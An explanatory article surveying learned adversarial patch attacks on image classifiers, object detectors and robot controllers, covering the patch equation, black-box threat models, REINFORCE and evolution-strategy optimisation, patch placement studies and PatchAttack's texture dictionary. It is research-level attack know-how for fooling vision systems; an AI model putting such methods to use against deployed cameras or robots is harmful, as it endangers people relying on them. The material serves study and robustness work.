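# Learned adversarial patches against image classifiers and object detectors

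## What is an adversarial patch, and what does a learned attack choose?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has replaced to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. These models are neural networks, mostly image classifiers and object detectors. A classifier gives one set of class scores for the whole image, while a detector returns many boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The attacker can make the patch as conspicuous as they like. Researchers study patches partly because anyone can print one and hold it in front of a camera, and partly because a model that withstands faint noise over the whole image may still fail when a small part of the image changes completely.

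In much of the early work, a person fixed the patch's location in advance or chose it at random, and an optimiser set the pixels. In learned attacks, a procedure that improves with feedback from a model makes more of these decisions. The procedure may be a reinforcement learning agent, a bandit algorithm (which learns by trial which of several options works best) or a trained generator network.

### The patch equation

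Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, write the altered image as a mixture of two images under a mask. With p for the patch content, their equation is

```
x_adv = (1 - A) * x + A * p
```

Here x is the clean image, A is a mask of zeros and ones with the same height and width, and the star multiplies arrays entry by entry. Take a greyscale image of three by three pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a patch that covers two pixels at the right edge:

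```
       x               A              p              x_adv

0.2  0.2  0.3       0  0  0      .    .    .      0.2  0.2  0.3
0.2  0.8  0.7       0  0  1      .    .   0.0     0.2  0.8  0.0
0.3  0.7  0.9       0  0  1      .    .   1.0     0.3  0.7  1.0
```

The patched image keeps the clean pixel where A is 0 and uses the value from p where A is 1. The dots mark entries of p that have no effect, because the mask multiplies them by zero. The attacker can move the patch by moving the ones in A, enlarge it by adding more ones, or change its appearance by changing p. In this example, the patch covers two of the nine pixels, or 22%. The L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) is √(0.7² + 0.1²), about 0.71.

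Most earlier adversarial examples changed every pixel, but none by more than a small bound. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, a reinforcement learning attack on classifiers, contrast imperceptible changes of small norm across the image with a perceptible, large-norm change in one place. That is right about what a viewer sees, but whether the patch is the larger change depends on the norm used. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels holds 270,000 values. If each moves by 0.05, the L2 distance is 0.05 × √270,000, or about 26. A patch over 3% of the same image replaces 8,100 values, and if each moves by 0.3, the L2 distance is 27. The two attacks are nearly the same size by L2 distance, but the patch's largest change to any single value is six times greater, and it alters only 3% of the image rather than all of it.

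An attacker only has to place a patch somewhere in the scene, whereas adding noise to the whole image requires control of the whole image. Liu and colleagues note in *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on object detectors, that such control is seldom feasible with a web camera or an autonomous vehicle.

### Black rectangles and a printed toaster

The first black-box patch attack came from a study of robustness. *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) tested how well classifiers ignore things that should not matter, such as shifts, distortions and occlusions. In the face recognition experiments, Fawzi and Frossard set all pixels inside three rectangles to zero and searched for rectangles that made the VGG-Face network name the wrong person. The search varied only the corners of the rectangles, since the pixel values inside them were fixed.

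Fawzi and Frossard searched with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that they ran for 1,000 steps. Each step shifts the corners of the rectangles slightly at random and computes a new score, which is the probability the classifier gives to wrong answers times a factor that shrinks as the covered area grows. If the score rises, the walk moves to the new rectangles. If it falls, the walk moves there only with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old. The search needs only the network's output probabilities, not access to its internals. Relatively small rectangles, often one over the nose, were enough to change the name the classifier gave to a face. Fawzi and Frossard chose the pictures they show from samples that had fooled the network and give no success rate for faces, so the experiment shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

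A year later the pattern became the main thing. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made one round sticker that works on any scene. They trained it to maximise an average:

```
p* = argmax over p of  E[ log Pr(target class | paste(p, x, l, t)) ]
```

The function paste applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to patch p and places it on image x at location l. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Because the background keeps changing during training, the patch's effect cannot depend on any particular one.

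The averaging comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), which named it expectation over transformation. Adversarial images of the time often stopped working when the camera moved, so Athalye and colleagues drew fresh random changes of angle, scale, light and noise at every optimisation step and followed the average gradient. In simulation, a classifier assigned their altered images to the chosen wrong class under 96.4% of random transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface texture. In 100 photographs, an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object. Athalye and colleagues limited that change by penalising visible differences, a penalty that Brown and colleagues dropped.

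In Brown and colleagues' best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labels a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch is placed on the table as a sticker, the label changes to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box result, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch. They also tested patches on a network left out of training, and compared all the results with those for a plain picture of a toaster. The plain picture fooled the classifiers far less often, which suggests that the patch does more than show them a toaster. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app they had not trained against, but only when it filled a large part of the view. They believe patches work because a classifier must choose one label for a picture with several things in it, so the most salient item determines the label, and a patch can be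 more salient than any real object. They did not test this explanation separately.

Newer networks have the same weakness. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between optimising patches against the detector YOLOv10 and retraining the detector on them. Retraining only partly restored the detector's accuracy against the next round of patches.

### What the attacker can see

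The difficulty of the problem depends on the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and may do. The survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) separates white-box attacks, which require the network's structure and trained parameters, from black-box attacks, which don't. A score-based attack sends images to the target model and reads the confidence scores. A decision-based attack gets only the final label. A transfer attack computes its image on a surrogate model, a network the attacker holds, and relies on the target making the same mistake. Some attacks combine these methods. For example, Wei and colleagues compute the pixels of their patch on surrogate models and tune the result by querying the target.

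Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how much each loss of information hinders an attacker. Their attacks are not patches, because they spread changes over the whole image, altering each pixel value by at most 0.05. Each attack tried to make InceptionV3, a classifier from 2015, choose a randomly selected wrong class.

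| What the attacker receives | Attack success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label alone | 90% | about 2.7 million |

The absolute numbers are out of date, and later attacks need far fewer queries, but the gap between the rows explains why most learned patch attacks assume access to scores. Queries also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions at the time, so a million queries would cost about $2,400.

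### What the attacker decides

Within a threat model, the attacker still has to choose where the patch goes, what it shows, how large it is, and how far its pixels may differ from those they replace. The simplest attacks put no limit on that difference. Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches, in which each pixel's value had to stay within a fixed distance of its value in a harmless starting picture.

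Even a small patch allows many options. A 40 × 40 pixel square fits into a 224 × 224 pixel image at 185 × 185 = 34,225 positions, and its content consists of 4,800 colour values. The choices of position and content also depend on each other, since a pattern that works in one place may fail in another.

A white-box attacker chooses the pixel values using gradients. For each pixel value, the gradient measures how fast the wrong answer's score would rise if that value increased slightly. Computing it means working backwards through the network's layers, which requires the weights. A black-box attacker sees only the final score, and one score for one image does not reveal which of 4,800 values to raise. Even with the weights, an attacker can't choose the patch's position this way, because the 1s in the mask sit at whole-number coordinates and the equation as it stands has no derivative with respect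 to a jump from column 17 to column 18. So the attacker needs a method that improves a choice by trying it, checking the score and adjusting.

### Reinforcement learning with two positions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, draws an action from a probability distribution called the policy, and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions with high rewards more probable. In Wei and colleagues' attack on face recognition, the state is the clean photograph, and the actions are the patch's position and a few settings that control its pixels. When the goal is any wrong identity, the reward is 1 minus the target model's confidence in the correct identity. When the goal is a particular wrong identity, the reward is the model's confidence in that identity.

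This is simpler than learning to play a game. There is no opponent, and each patch is rewarded immediately, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of many earlier moves led to the reward. Wei and colleagues' agent also starts from random parameters on every new photograph, so everything it learns comes from the queries it makes during that attack.

The usual training rule is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial it changes a policy parameter w by

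```
Δw = α × (r - b) × ∂ ln π(a) / ∂w
```

where a is the action just drawn, π(a) its probability under the policy, r the reward, b a baseline for comparison and α the learning rate. The derivative points in the direction that makes a more likely. The factor r − b determines whether w goes in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

Suppose a patch can go on the left or the right of an image. One parameter, w, sets the policy. The probability of choosing "right" is q = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.5 when w = 0. The derivative is 1 − q after a draw of "right" and −q after a draw of "left". A patch on the left leaves the classifier 90% confident in the true class, for a reward of 0.1. A patch on the right lowers confidence to 40%, for a reward of 0.6. The agent does not have these values in advance. Let α = 2 and b = 0.3.

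The agent draws "right". The update is 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.3, which raises w to 0.3 and the probability of "right" from 0.50 to about 0.57. Had it drawn "left" instead, the update would have been 2 × (0.1 − 0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.2, and the probability of "right" would still have risen, to about 0.55, because a bad result on the left is also evidence for the right.

Without the baseline (b = 0), the same two draws give updates of 0.6 and −0.1. A draw of "left" now makes "left" more likely, because its reward of 0.1 is positive. The average of the two possible updates is 0.25 in both versions, which equals α times the slope of the expected reward at w = 0, where the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.125. So the baseline doesn't change the average update but reduces the scatter around it, which matters when every draw uses a query. Williams proved more generally that the average REINFORCE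 update never points against the gradient of expected reward and, with a common learning rate, is proportional to it. This holds on average, so a short run of trials can still go the wrong way.

The reason it works fits on one line. For any policy π and any reward F,

```
∇E[F] = Σ F(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) F(a) ∇ln π(a) = E[ F(a) ∇ln π(a) ]
```

because ∇π = π ∇ln π. The expression on the right contains the derivative of the attacker's own policy, which the attacker knows, and the values of F, which queries supply. No derivative of the target model appears anywhere.

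The rule stays the same with thousands of positions. Wei and colleagues' agent is a network that outputs a map the size of the photograph. A softmax (a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities) converts the map into a policy over positions, and the attackers set the probability of forbidden places, such as the eyes and mouth, to zero. Each update averages over five draws, which require five queries, and training stops when the attack succeeds or after 50 updates.

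### Natural evolution strategies

The same identity yields an estimate of the gradient for the pixels. In natural evolution strategies, or NES, the "policy" is a cloud of random variations around the current image or patch, and the attacker moves the centre of the cloud towards the variations that scored well. In the form that Ilyas and colleagues use, the attacker draws n random noise patterns u, adds each to the current pixels p at a small strength σ, also subtracts it, and computes

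```
g = 1/(2nσ) × Σ [ F(p + σu) - F(p - σu) ] × u
```

For example, suppose a patch has two pixels, σ = 0.1 and the pattern u = (1.2, −0.5). If adding the pattern gives a score of 0.62 and subtracting it gives 0.58, this pair estimates the gradient as 0.04 / 0.2 × (1.2, −0.5) = (0.24, −0.10), which means brightening the first pixel and darkening the second a little. One pair gives only a crude estimate, so it is better to average over many pairs, each of which takes two queries. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than the older method of changing one pixel value at a time. NES is still used for patches. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) present PatchBandit, which uses a bandit algorithm to propose the position and NES to improve the pixels there,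 and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

### How to tell whether an attack worked

A classifier scores every class and gives the highest-scoring one as its answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if that answer becomes wrong, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, which is harder. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that meet the attack's criterion. Wei and colleagues' best rate was 96.65% for any wrong identity, against the FaceNet model, and 72.83% for a chosen identity. The rate depends on which images are counted. Wei and colleagues include only photographs that the model recognised correctly beforehand. Counting images the model already got wrong would credit the patch with mistakes it did not cause.

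A detector returns a list of boxes after several internal filtering steps, so a study has to define what counts as a successful attack. MohajerAnsari and colleagues take the class with the highest confidence in the clean image, then measure the highest confidence of any box of that class after the patch is added. They count a success only if this number drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. Under this rule, a bicycle that the detector now labels a motorbike counts as suppressed. A second bicycle elsewhere in the picture can cause a successful attack on the first to be counted as a failure.

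The test uses the plain image, without random transformations, because a patch trained with expectation over transformation can improve on average over many distorted views and still fail on the view the camera captures.

An attack's efficiency is measured in queries, but papers count them differently, so comparing their figures is of little use without knowing what each paper counted. Wei and colleagues report the average for successful attacks, which excludes the queries used in failed ones. Ilyas and colleagues report medians. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give a median of 49 calls for PatchBandit on YOLOv5 when comparing it with earlier work, but their results table lists 1,079 queries for what appears to be the same configuration.

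Patch area should be reported with both figures, because a large enough patch needs no design to hide the object. This is why a control patch with no optimised pattern is so useful. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also multiply median queries by median area to get a single score, where lower is better for the attacker. On YOLOv5, the attack with the lowest score uses a fixed-size patch that covers 14.8% of the image, while the adaptive patch covers 8.3%, so the score can favour the conspicuous patches it should penalise.

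Detector studies often report mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more real objects but also produces more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Missed objects and high-confidence false boxes both lower mAP, so a low mAP alone does not identify the kind of failure. A patch that disrupts detection elsewhere in the image can also lower mAP. According to MohajerAnsari and colleagues' summary of the *DPatch* results, a single 40-by-40-pixel patch reduced mAP on the VOC 2007 dataset from 65.7% to zero, whereas Brown and colleagues had expected a toaster patch to leave a detector's other detections unchanged.

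## How much does the position of a patch matter?

The effect of position is easiest to see when only the patch's location changes. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested this on a very large scale in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* and named the resulting dataset PatchMap. They used a published set of patches that Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, had optimised against several classifiers at once so that the patches would also work on others.

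### One patch at every position

PatchMap's design places ten patches at three sizes (squares of 50, 25 and 10 pixels) on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On each 224 × 224 image, the patch is centred on every second pixel in both directions, which gives 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. The target is ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015.

The full design would need about 19 billion predictions, but Kimhi and colleagues report only 110 to 150 million. According to the journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), the first release covers only two patches and 2,000 images, which gives 2 × 3 × 2,000 × 12,544, or about 150 million, predictions. Kimhi and colleagues chose these two patches, which target the classes "plate" and "electric guitar", because they did better at their best positions than the other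 eight patches in a trial on 50 images. A typical patch would therefore probably score lower.

For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly without a patch, the benchmark records whether the patch changed the predicted label at any position, and the largest drop in confidence in the correct class across all positions. The drops reported here are averages over images.

| Patch size | Patch area | Label changes somewhere (plate / guitar) | Largest confidence drop (plate / guitar) |
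|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 84% / 94% | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 79% / 82% | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 69% / 71% | 0.45 / 0.48 |

Kimhi and colleagues give the area of the smallest patch as 2%, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2%. The bottom row is less remarkable than that small area suggests, because one success in up to 12,544 tries is enough and any wrong label counts. Some images are so close to being labelled differently that a plain mark in the right place might change the label, as Fawzi and Frossard's black rectangles did on faces. PatchMap has no plain square as a control, so it can't show how much of the 69% or 71% comes from the pattern.

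Most of the sensitive positions lie on the object, especially on parts that identify it, such as a dog's head, but much of the object is not particularly sensitive. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson (2026) add that large patches have broad sensitive regions and small ones have narrow peaks of sensitivity.

### A placement rule without queries

Trying every position would take an attacker thousands of queries per image, so Kimhi and colleagues tested a shortcut that needs none. In effect, the shortcut puts the patch where it covers the most object. A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a type of object or to the background, processes the clean image. The shortcut then subtracts each pixel's background probability from 1, adds up the results under each possible patch position, and picks the position with the highest total.

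The table compares this rule on ResNet-50 with random placement and with the best position for each image from the exhaustive search. The last column comes from the 2,000-image subset, so the comparison is approximate.

| Patch | Random position | Segmentation rule | Best position for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 × 50 | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| Guitar, 50 × 50 | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Plate, 25 × 25 | 19% | 21% | 79% |
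| Guitar, 25 × 25 | 19% | 22% | 82% |

The rule helps, but it achieves only a small part of the gain from a perfect choice of position. On images where the patch works in at least one position, the average share of positions that work is about 46% for the large plate patch and 24% for the medium one, so the smaller patch needs more careful placement. These figures come from dividing the table's first column by its last, since the success rate of random placement equals the average share of positions that work across all images.

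Kimhi and colleagues tested the rule on five classifiers, including a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images to make it more robust. With the large plate patch, the success rate rose from 57% to 63% on ResNet-18, from 37% to 43% on EfficientNet-B1, and from 36% to 39% on the robust ResNet-50. They claim an average gain of 8 percentage points over random placement, but the gains in the preprint's main table range from 2 to 7 points and average about 4. They also claim a gain of 13 points over a fixed position near the image centre, which matches the results for the large plate patch on the four ordinary classifiers but not the table as a whole. The fixed position usually did worse than a random one.

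All five classifiers use designs from 2019 or earlier. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), which uses a trained generator to make patches, also tested position on newer networks, including the large vision transformer ViT-L/14. On German traffic signs, the best positions came from Grad-CAM, which uses a classifier's gradients to find the regions that contribute most to its answer. Random placement was generally weaker, and the centre gave mixed results. So newer classifiers are also sensitive to position, though Grad-CAM, unlike the segmentation rule, requires access to a network's gradients.

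### Moving the patch while optimising it

PatchMap keeps the pixels fixed. If the attacker can change them too, a poor position may matter less because the attacker can adapt the pattern to it. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) studied this in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, using a white-box attack that makes a separate patch for each image.

In each iteration, the attack first uses the gradient to move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers confidence in the correct class. It then tries the patch two pixels further up, down, left and right, and runs the classifier on each version. The patch moves in the direction that lowers this confidence most, or stays put if none does. Kimhi and colleagues describe this as gradient descent on both the pixels and the position, but the position step uses trial and error instead of a gradient.

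Rao and colleagues used 32 × 32 pixel images from CIFAR10, a set of everyday objects and animals, and GTSRB, the German traffic sign set. The patch measured 8 × 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and could not overlap the central 10 × 10 pixels. They report robust test error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong either with or without the patch. Each attack had 33 attempts per image, and the image counted as an error if any attempt succeeded.

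| Data and classifier | Fixed near a corner | Random position | Random start, then moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR10, trained on randomly placed patches | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| GTSRB, trained on randomly placed patches | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |

On the ordinary CIFAR10 classifier, position hardly matters, because an optimised patch succeeds almost anywhere. On ordinary GTSRB, it matters a lot: the corner patch mostly fails, while random placement reaches 95.4%. But each of the 33 attempts starts at a new random position, so random placement is already a crude search for a good position. Moving the patch during optimisation then adds between 0 and about 5 points. Rao and colleagues call the 2.4-point gain on the hardened CIFAR10 classifier relatively minor. Moving the patch also takes more computation,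 since testing four directions raises the number of forward passes (runs of the classifier) per iteration from one to five.

Rao and colleagues built the attack mainly to produce training examples, and it had more effect in that role. Under the strongest attack, a CIFAR10 classifier had an error of 45.1% when trained with the version that tests all four directions per iteration, and 63.3% when trained on randomly placed patches. When both kinds of training used the same number of forward passes, random placement gave the lower error, 35.7% against 56.5%. On GTSRB, a version that tests only one random direction per iteration still did better than random placement with equal forward passes, with an error of 10.4% against 20.0%. The networks and images were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to current classifiers.

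### Under the object or beside it

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, found a much larger effect of position, but their targets were neither classifiers nor object detectors. They attacked robot controllers, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. (Robotics researchers call these controllers "policies", a different use of the word from the one in reinforcement learning.)

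In simulation, a patch 25 centimetres wide lay either under an object the robot had to handle or on the table at the lower left, centre or lower right of the camera's view. Its pattern and size stayed the same. Each controller made 400 attempts per position, and a lower success rate means a stronger attack.

| Controller | Robot success, most damaging tabletop position | Robot success, patch under the object | Difference in points |
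|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 76.00% | 35.25% | 40.75 |
| LaWAM | 80.25% | 41.75% | 38.50 |
| Cosmos Policy | 76.75% | 41.25% | 35.50 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 75.25% | 49.25% | 26.00 |
| π0 | 50.00% | 24.25% | 25.75 |

Liu and colleagues give the range 25.75 to 40.75 as percentages, but the numbers are percentage points. A second patch, which they optimised with a different measure of disruption, gave differences of 24.50 to 44.50 points.

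Position alone may not explain all of the difference. Liu and colleagues optimised both patches under objects, which put the tabletop positions at a disadvantage. A patch of random pixels under the object also cut FastWAM's success from 95.5% to 62.25%, a larger drop than the optimised patches caused from any of the tabletop positions. Liu and colleagues report no results for a random patch at those positions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from having any unfamiliar square under the object.

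Another of their experiments suggests that the training position isn't the whole explanation. In six tasks with two objects to move, they shifted the patch from under the first object to under the second, a position not used during optimisation. With the first patch, the robot succeeded in only 10 of 300 attempts. In 87% of the failures, it had already dealt with the first object correctly. The patch still worked in a new place as long as an object the robot needed was on top of it.

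### Why one detector study found no effect

In the original *DPatch* experiments, the position of the patch made almost no difference. They targeted Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. One 20 × 20 pixel patch was trained and tested in the top left corner, and another at random positions. The first lowered mAP from 75.10% to 25.14% and the second to 25.51%, and no class's score differed by more than one point between the two. *DPatch* concludes that an attacker can put the patch anywhere. It argues that the detector searches the whole image for regions, so it will find a patch that passes for the only valid region wherever the patch is.

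This comparison is between averages, and equal averages can hide large differences within single images. Suppose a patch works at the positions marked 1:

```
            A   B   C   D
image 1     1   0   1   0
image 2     0   1   0   1
image 3     1   1   0   0
image 4     0   0   1   1
```

Each position works on two of the four images, so any fixed position scores 50%, and random placement also averages 50%. An attacker who picks the right position for each image scores 100%. *DPatch* compared a fixed position with the random average, whereas PatchMap's highest figures come from the best position for each image. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also point out that *DPatch* did not search densely for good positions.

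*DPatch* also did not report what happens when a finished corner patch is moved elsewhere. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on FastWAM in *TAPDreamer*. Their patch replaced a fixed square of the camera image, about 6.5% of the input. In the upper left corner, where they had optimised it, the patch cut the robot's success rate from 97.65% to zero. When they copied it unchanged to the other three corners, the success rate was between 93.5% and 95%, close to the result with random pixels. New patches optimised for each of those corners reduced the success rate to zero again.

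So an attacker who could make a new patch could use any of the four corners equally well, but a finished patch worked in only one. Its optimisation required it to work across many tasks, but not in more than one place. Using random positions during training adds that second requirement, which may be why the second *DPatch* patch did as well on average as the first. On some images, though, some positions still work better than others, so an attack that chooses pattern and position together, like Wei and colleagues' on faces, may still gain.

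The effect of position also depends on the attacker's goal. A patch that draws a detector's attention to itself may work far from any object, but one meant to hide or change a particular object probably has to be near it. MohajerAnsari and colleagues note that an early printed patch for hiding people from the detector YOLOv2 had to be on the torso. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes an attack in which a separate trigger changes the patch's effect. On YOLOv5, the attack's success rate fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the trigger moved away from a stop sign, and beyond 30 centimetres the trigger had almost no influence. According to the paper, the likely reasons are that the optimisation included too few different positions and that each unit in a convolutional network responds to only a limited part of the image. More varied training positions could fix only the first problem.

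## How does a reinforcement learning agent build a patch from ready-made textures?

An attacker who sets every pixel of a patch by querying the model has to find thousands of colour values, and each query returns only one score. PatchAttack avoids most of this search by using a library of textures, each typical of one object class, which Yang and colleagues prepare before the attack. The agent only has to choose a texture, cut a square from it and decide where to place the square. The method grew out of a version with plain rectangles, which works in much the same way and is easier to explain first.

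### Plain rectangles, one coordinate at a time

The plain version of the attack puts three rectangles on the photograph and sets every pixel inside them to zero. These pixels look grey because the classifier's inputs are scaled so that zero is the average colour. Two opposite corners define a rectangle, so the agent outputs four coordinates per rectangle, or twelve in all.

A 224 × 224 image offers about 2.5 billion ways to choose two corners, far too many for a network to output a probability for each. The agent therefore chooses the coordinates one after another. It is an LSTM, a network that works through a sequence step by step and carries a summary of the earlier steps forward. At each step it outputs probabilities for the next coordinate, draws one value and feeds that value into the following step. For one rectangle, the probability of the whole choice is

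```
P(a) = P(a1) × P(a2 | a1) × P(a3 | a1, a2) × P(a4 | a1, a2, a3)
```

Each factor needs at most 224 probabilities. The second corner can also depend on the first. Without this dependence, the agent could not learn to keep a rectangle small.

This design follows *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which used it to look for weaknesses in classifiers of computer-rendered objects. For each rendering, the agent chose nine settings, such as camera distance and lamp brightness, from 100 values each. The LSTM received only its own earlier choices, so it learned about the object only from the rewards, and did so slowly. After 100 iterations, the average confidence of the classifier ResNet-34 in the true class had fallen only from 69.0% to 68.6%. After 500, it was 13.1%.

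In PatchAttack, the attacker pastes the rectangles onto the photograph, queries the target model and computes a reward r. Training then adjusts the agent to reduce the loss −r ln P, where P is the product of the twelve probabilities. This is Williams's REINFORCE rule with the whole sequence treated as one action. Yang and colleagues also subtract a baseline from the reward. In a second version, the agent also chooses each rectangle's colour, which adds red, green and blue values to the four coordinates.

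### What the reward pays for

The reward combines the target model's score with a penalty on area:

```
untargeted:  r = ln(1 - y) - A/σ²
targeted:    r = ln(y')    - A/σ²
```

Here y is the model's probability for the true class, y' its probability for the class the attacker wants, and A the area that the rectangles cover. The attacker sets σ, and a smaller σ increases the penalty on area.

The logarithm helps most at the start of a targeted attack, when y' may be close to zero. Raising y' from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. If the reward were the probability itself, as in Wei and colleagues' attack on face recognition, the first increase would add only 0.0009, and the agent would have little to learn from.

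The original paper's untargeted reward is ln(1 − y), where y is the true class's score. Mahmood and Rathbun's survey instead gives ln(y' − y), with y' as the score of some other class. That expression is undefined until the other class scores higher than the true one, so it can't guide an agent towards its first success.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the penalty works. The agent has tried a small set and a large set of rectangles in an untargeted attack, and A is measured as a fraction of the image.

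| Illustrative values | Small rectangles | Large rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Area A | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| True-class probability y | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ln(1 − y) | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| Reward if σ² = 0.2 | −0.76 | −1.11 |
| Reward if σ² = 1 | −0.56 | −0.31 |

With σ² = 0.2, the small rectangles get a higher reward, although they leave the classifier more confident in the right answer. With σ² = 1, the large ones do. The two sets tie at a σ² of about 0.37. If the clean image has a true-class probability of 0.95, covering nothing avoids the penalty but gets a reward of ln(0.05), or about −3.0, which is lower than the reward for either set.

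The reward has no term for whether the label has changed. At y = 0.40, the true class may still have the highest score, so with a heavy enough penalty, a small patch that fails could get a higher reward than a larger one that succeeds. The attacker has to find a σ that avoids this.

### Removing evidence and adding it

Plain rectangles were effective at making the classifier get images wrong, but much less effective at making it choose a particular class. On ResNet-50, the coloured version reduced accuracy to zero in the untargeted test. In the targeted test, it produced the chosen class for only 25.9% of images, although the rectangles covered 18.45% of the picture on average.

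Yang and colleagues' explanation is that plain patches remove information from an image without adding any. A classifier computes a raw score for every class and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Take a photograph of a golden retriever and a classifier with three classes (the numbers are again invented):

| Class | Raw score, clean | Probability, clean | Raw score, head covered | Probability, head covered |
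|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 6 | 88.0% | 3 | 37.5% |
| Labrador | 4 | 11.9% | 3.5 | 61.8% |
| Toaster | −1 | 0.08% | −1 | 0.69% |

Covering the head lowers the correct class's score by three points and its closest rival's by half a point. The label changes to "Labrador", so an untargeted attack has succeeded. The probability of "toaster" has risen more than eightfold, but only because the other scores fell, and it is still under 1%. To get "toaster", the attacker would have to remove nearly all the evidence for both dog classes or raise the toaster score by more than 4.5 points, which requires something that looks like a toaster to the network.

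The explanation fits the results, though not quite in its strict form, because plain rectangles did produce the chosen answer for about a quarter of the images. A coloured rectangle does add some information, namely a colour and four straight edges. In the untargeted tests, letting the agent choose the colour also reduced the average area across four networks from 6.67% to 5.37%. Yang and colleagues took this as a reason to try richer patterns.

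### How the texture dictionary is made

The dictionary holds 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues make it once, before any attack, using the ImageNet training photographs and their own copy of the VGG19 classifier. Making it requires no queries to the target model.

The first step is to remove the background from the source images. Grad-CAM scores each region's contribution to VGG19's prediction from 0 to 1. Masking every region that scores 0.8 or lower keeps an angler's hands, for example, out of a fish texture.

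Next they turn each masked photograph into a list of numbers that describes its texture. The method comes from *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). A convolutional network contains many filters, each of which responds to a certain pattern wherever it occurs. A texture looks much the same all over, so a description of it should record which patterns occur together and ignore where. The Gram matrix does this. For every pair of filters, it multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products. Suppose one filter responds to stripes and another to orange, at four positions:

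```
position      1   2   3   4
stripes       2   0   1   0
orange        1   0   1   0
```

The entry for stripes with orange is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3. The entry for stripes with themselves is 5, and for orange with itself 2. Shuffling the four columns changes none of these numbers, which is how the matrix discards position. If the orange patches moved to positions 2 and 4 while the stripes stayed where they were, the entry for the pair would fall to 0, because the image would no longer contain orange stripes. (Filters in a trained network seldom have such tidy meanings.)

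Yang and colleagues compute Gram matrices at four layers of VGG19, from an early layer that responds to edges and colours to a later one that responds to larger patterns. They join the four matrices end to end, which gives 348,160 numbers per photograph.

They then sort the photographs of each class into 30 groups with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest group centre and moves each centre to the average of the items assigned to it. If they use every training photograph, each group has about 43 members on average. The centres are meant to keep what many photographs of a class share, and using 30 of them is meant to preserve some variety.

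A group centre is a list of numbers, so the last step makes a picture to match it. An optimiser starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the picture's Gram matrices are close to the centre. This takes 10,000 steps per texture, or 300 million steps for all 30,000 textures.

The resulting textures match the statistics of real photographs. Yang and colleagues did not optimise them to raise VGG19's score for a class, because they wanted textures that would also work on other networks, and patches they optimised directly against VGG19 hardly worked on any other.

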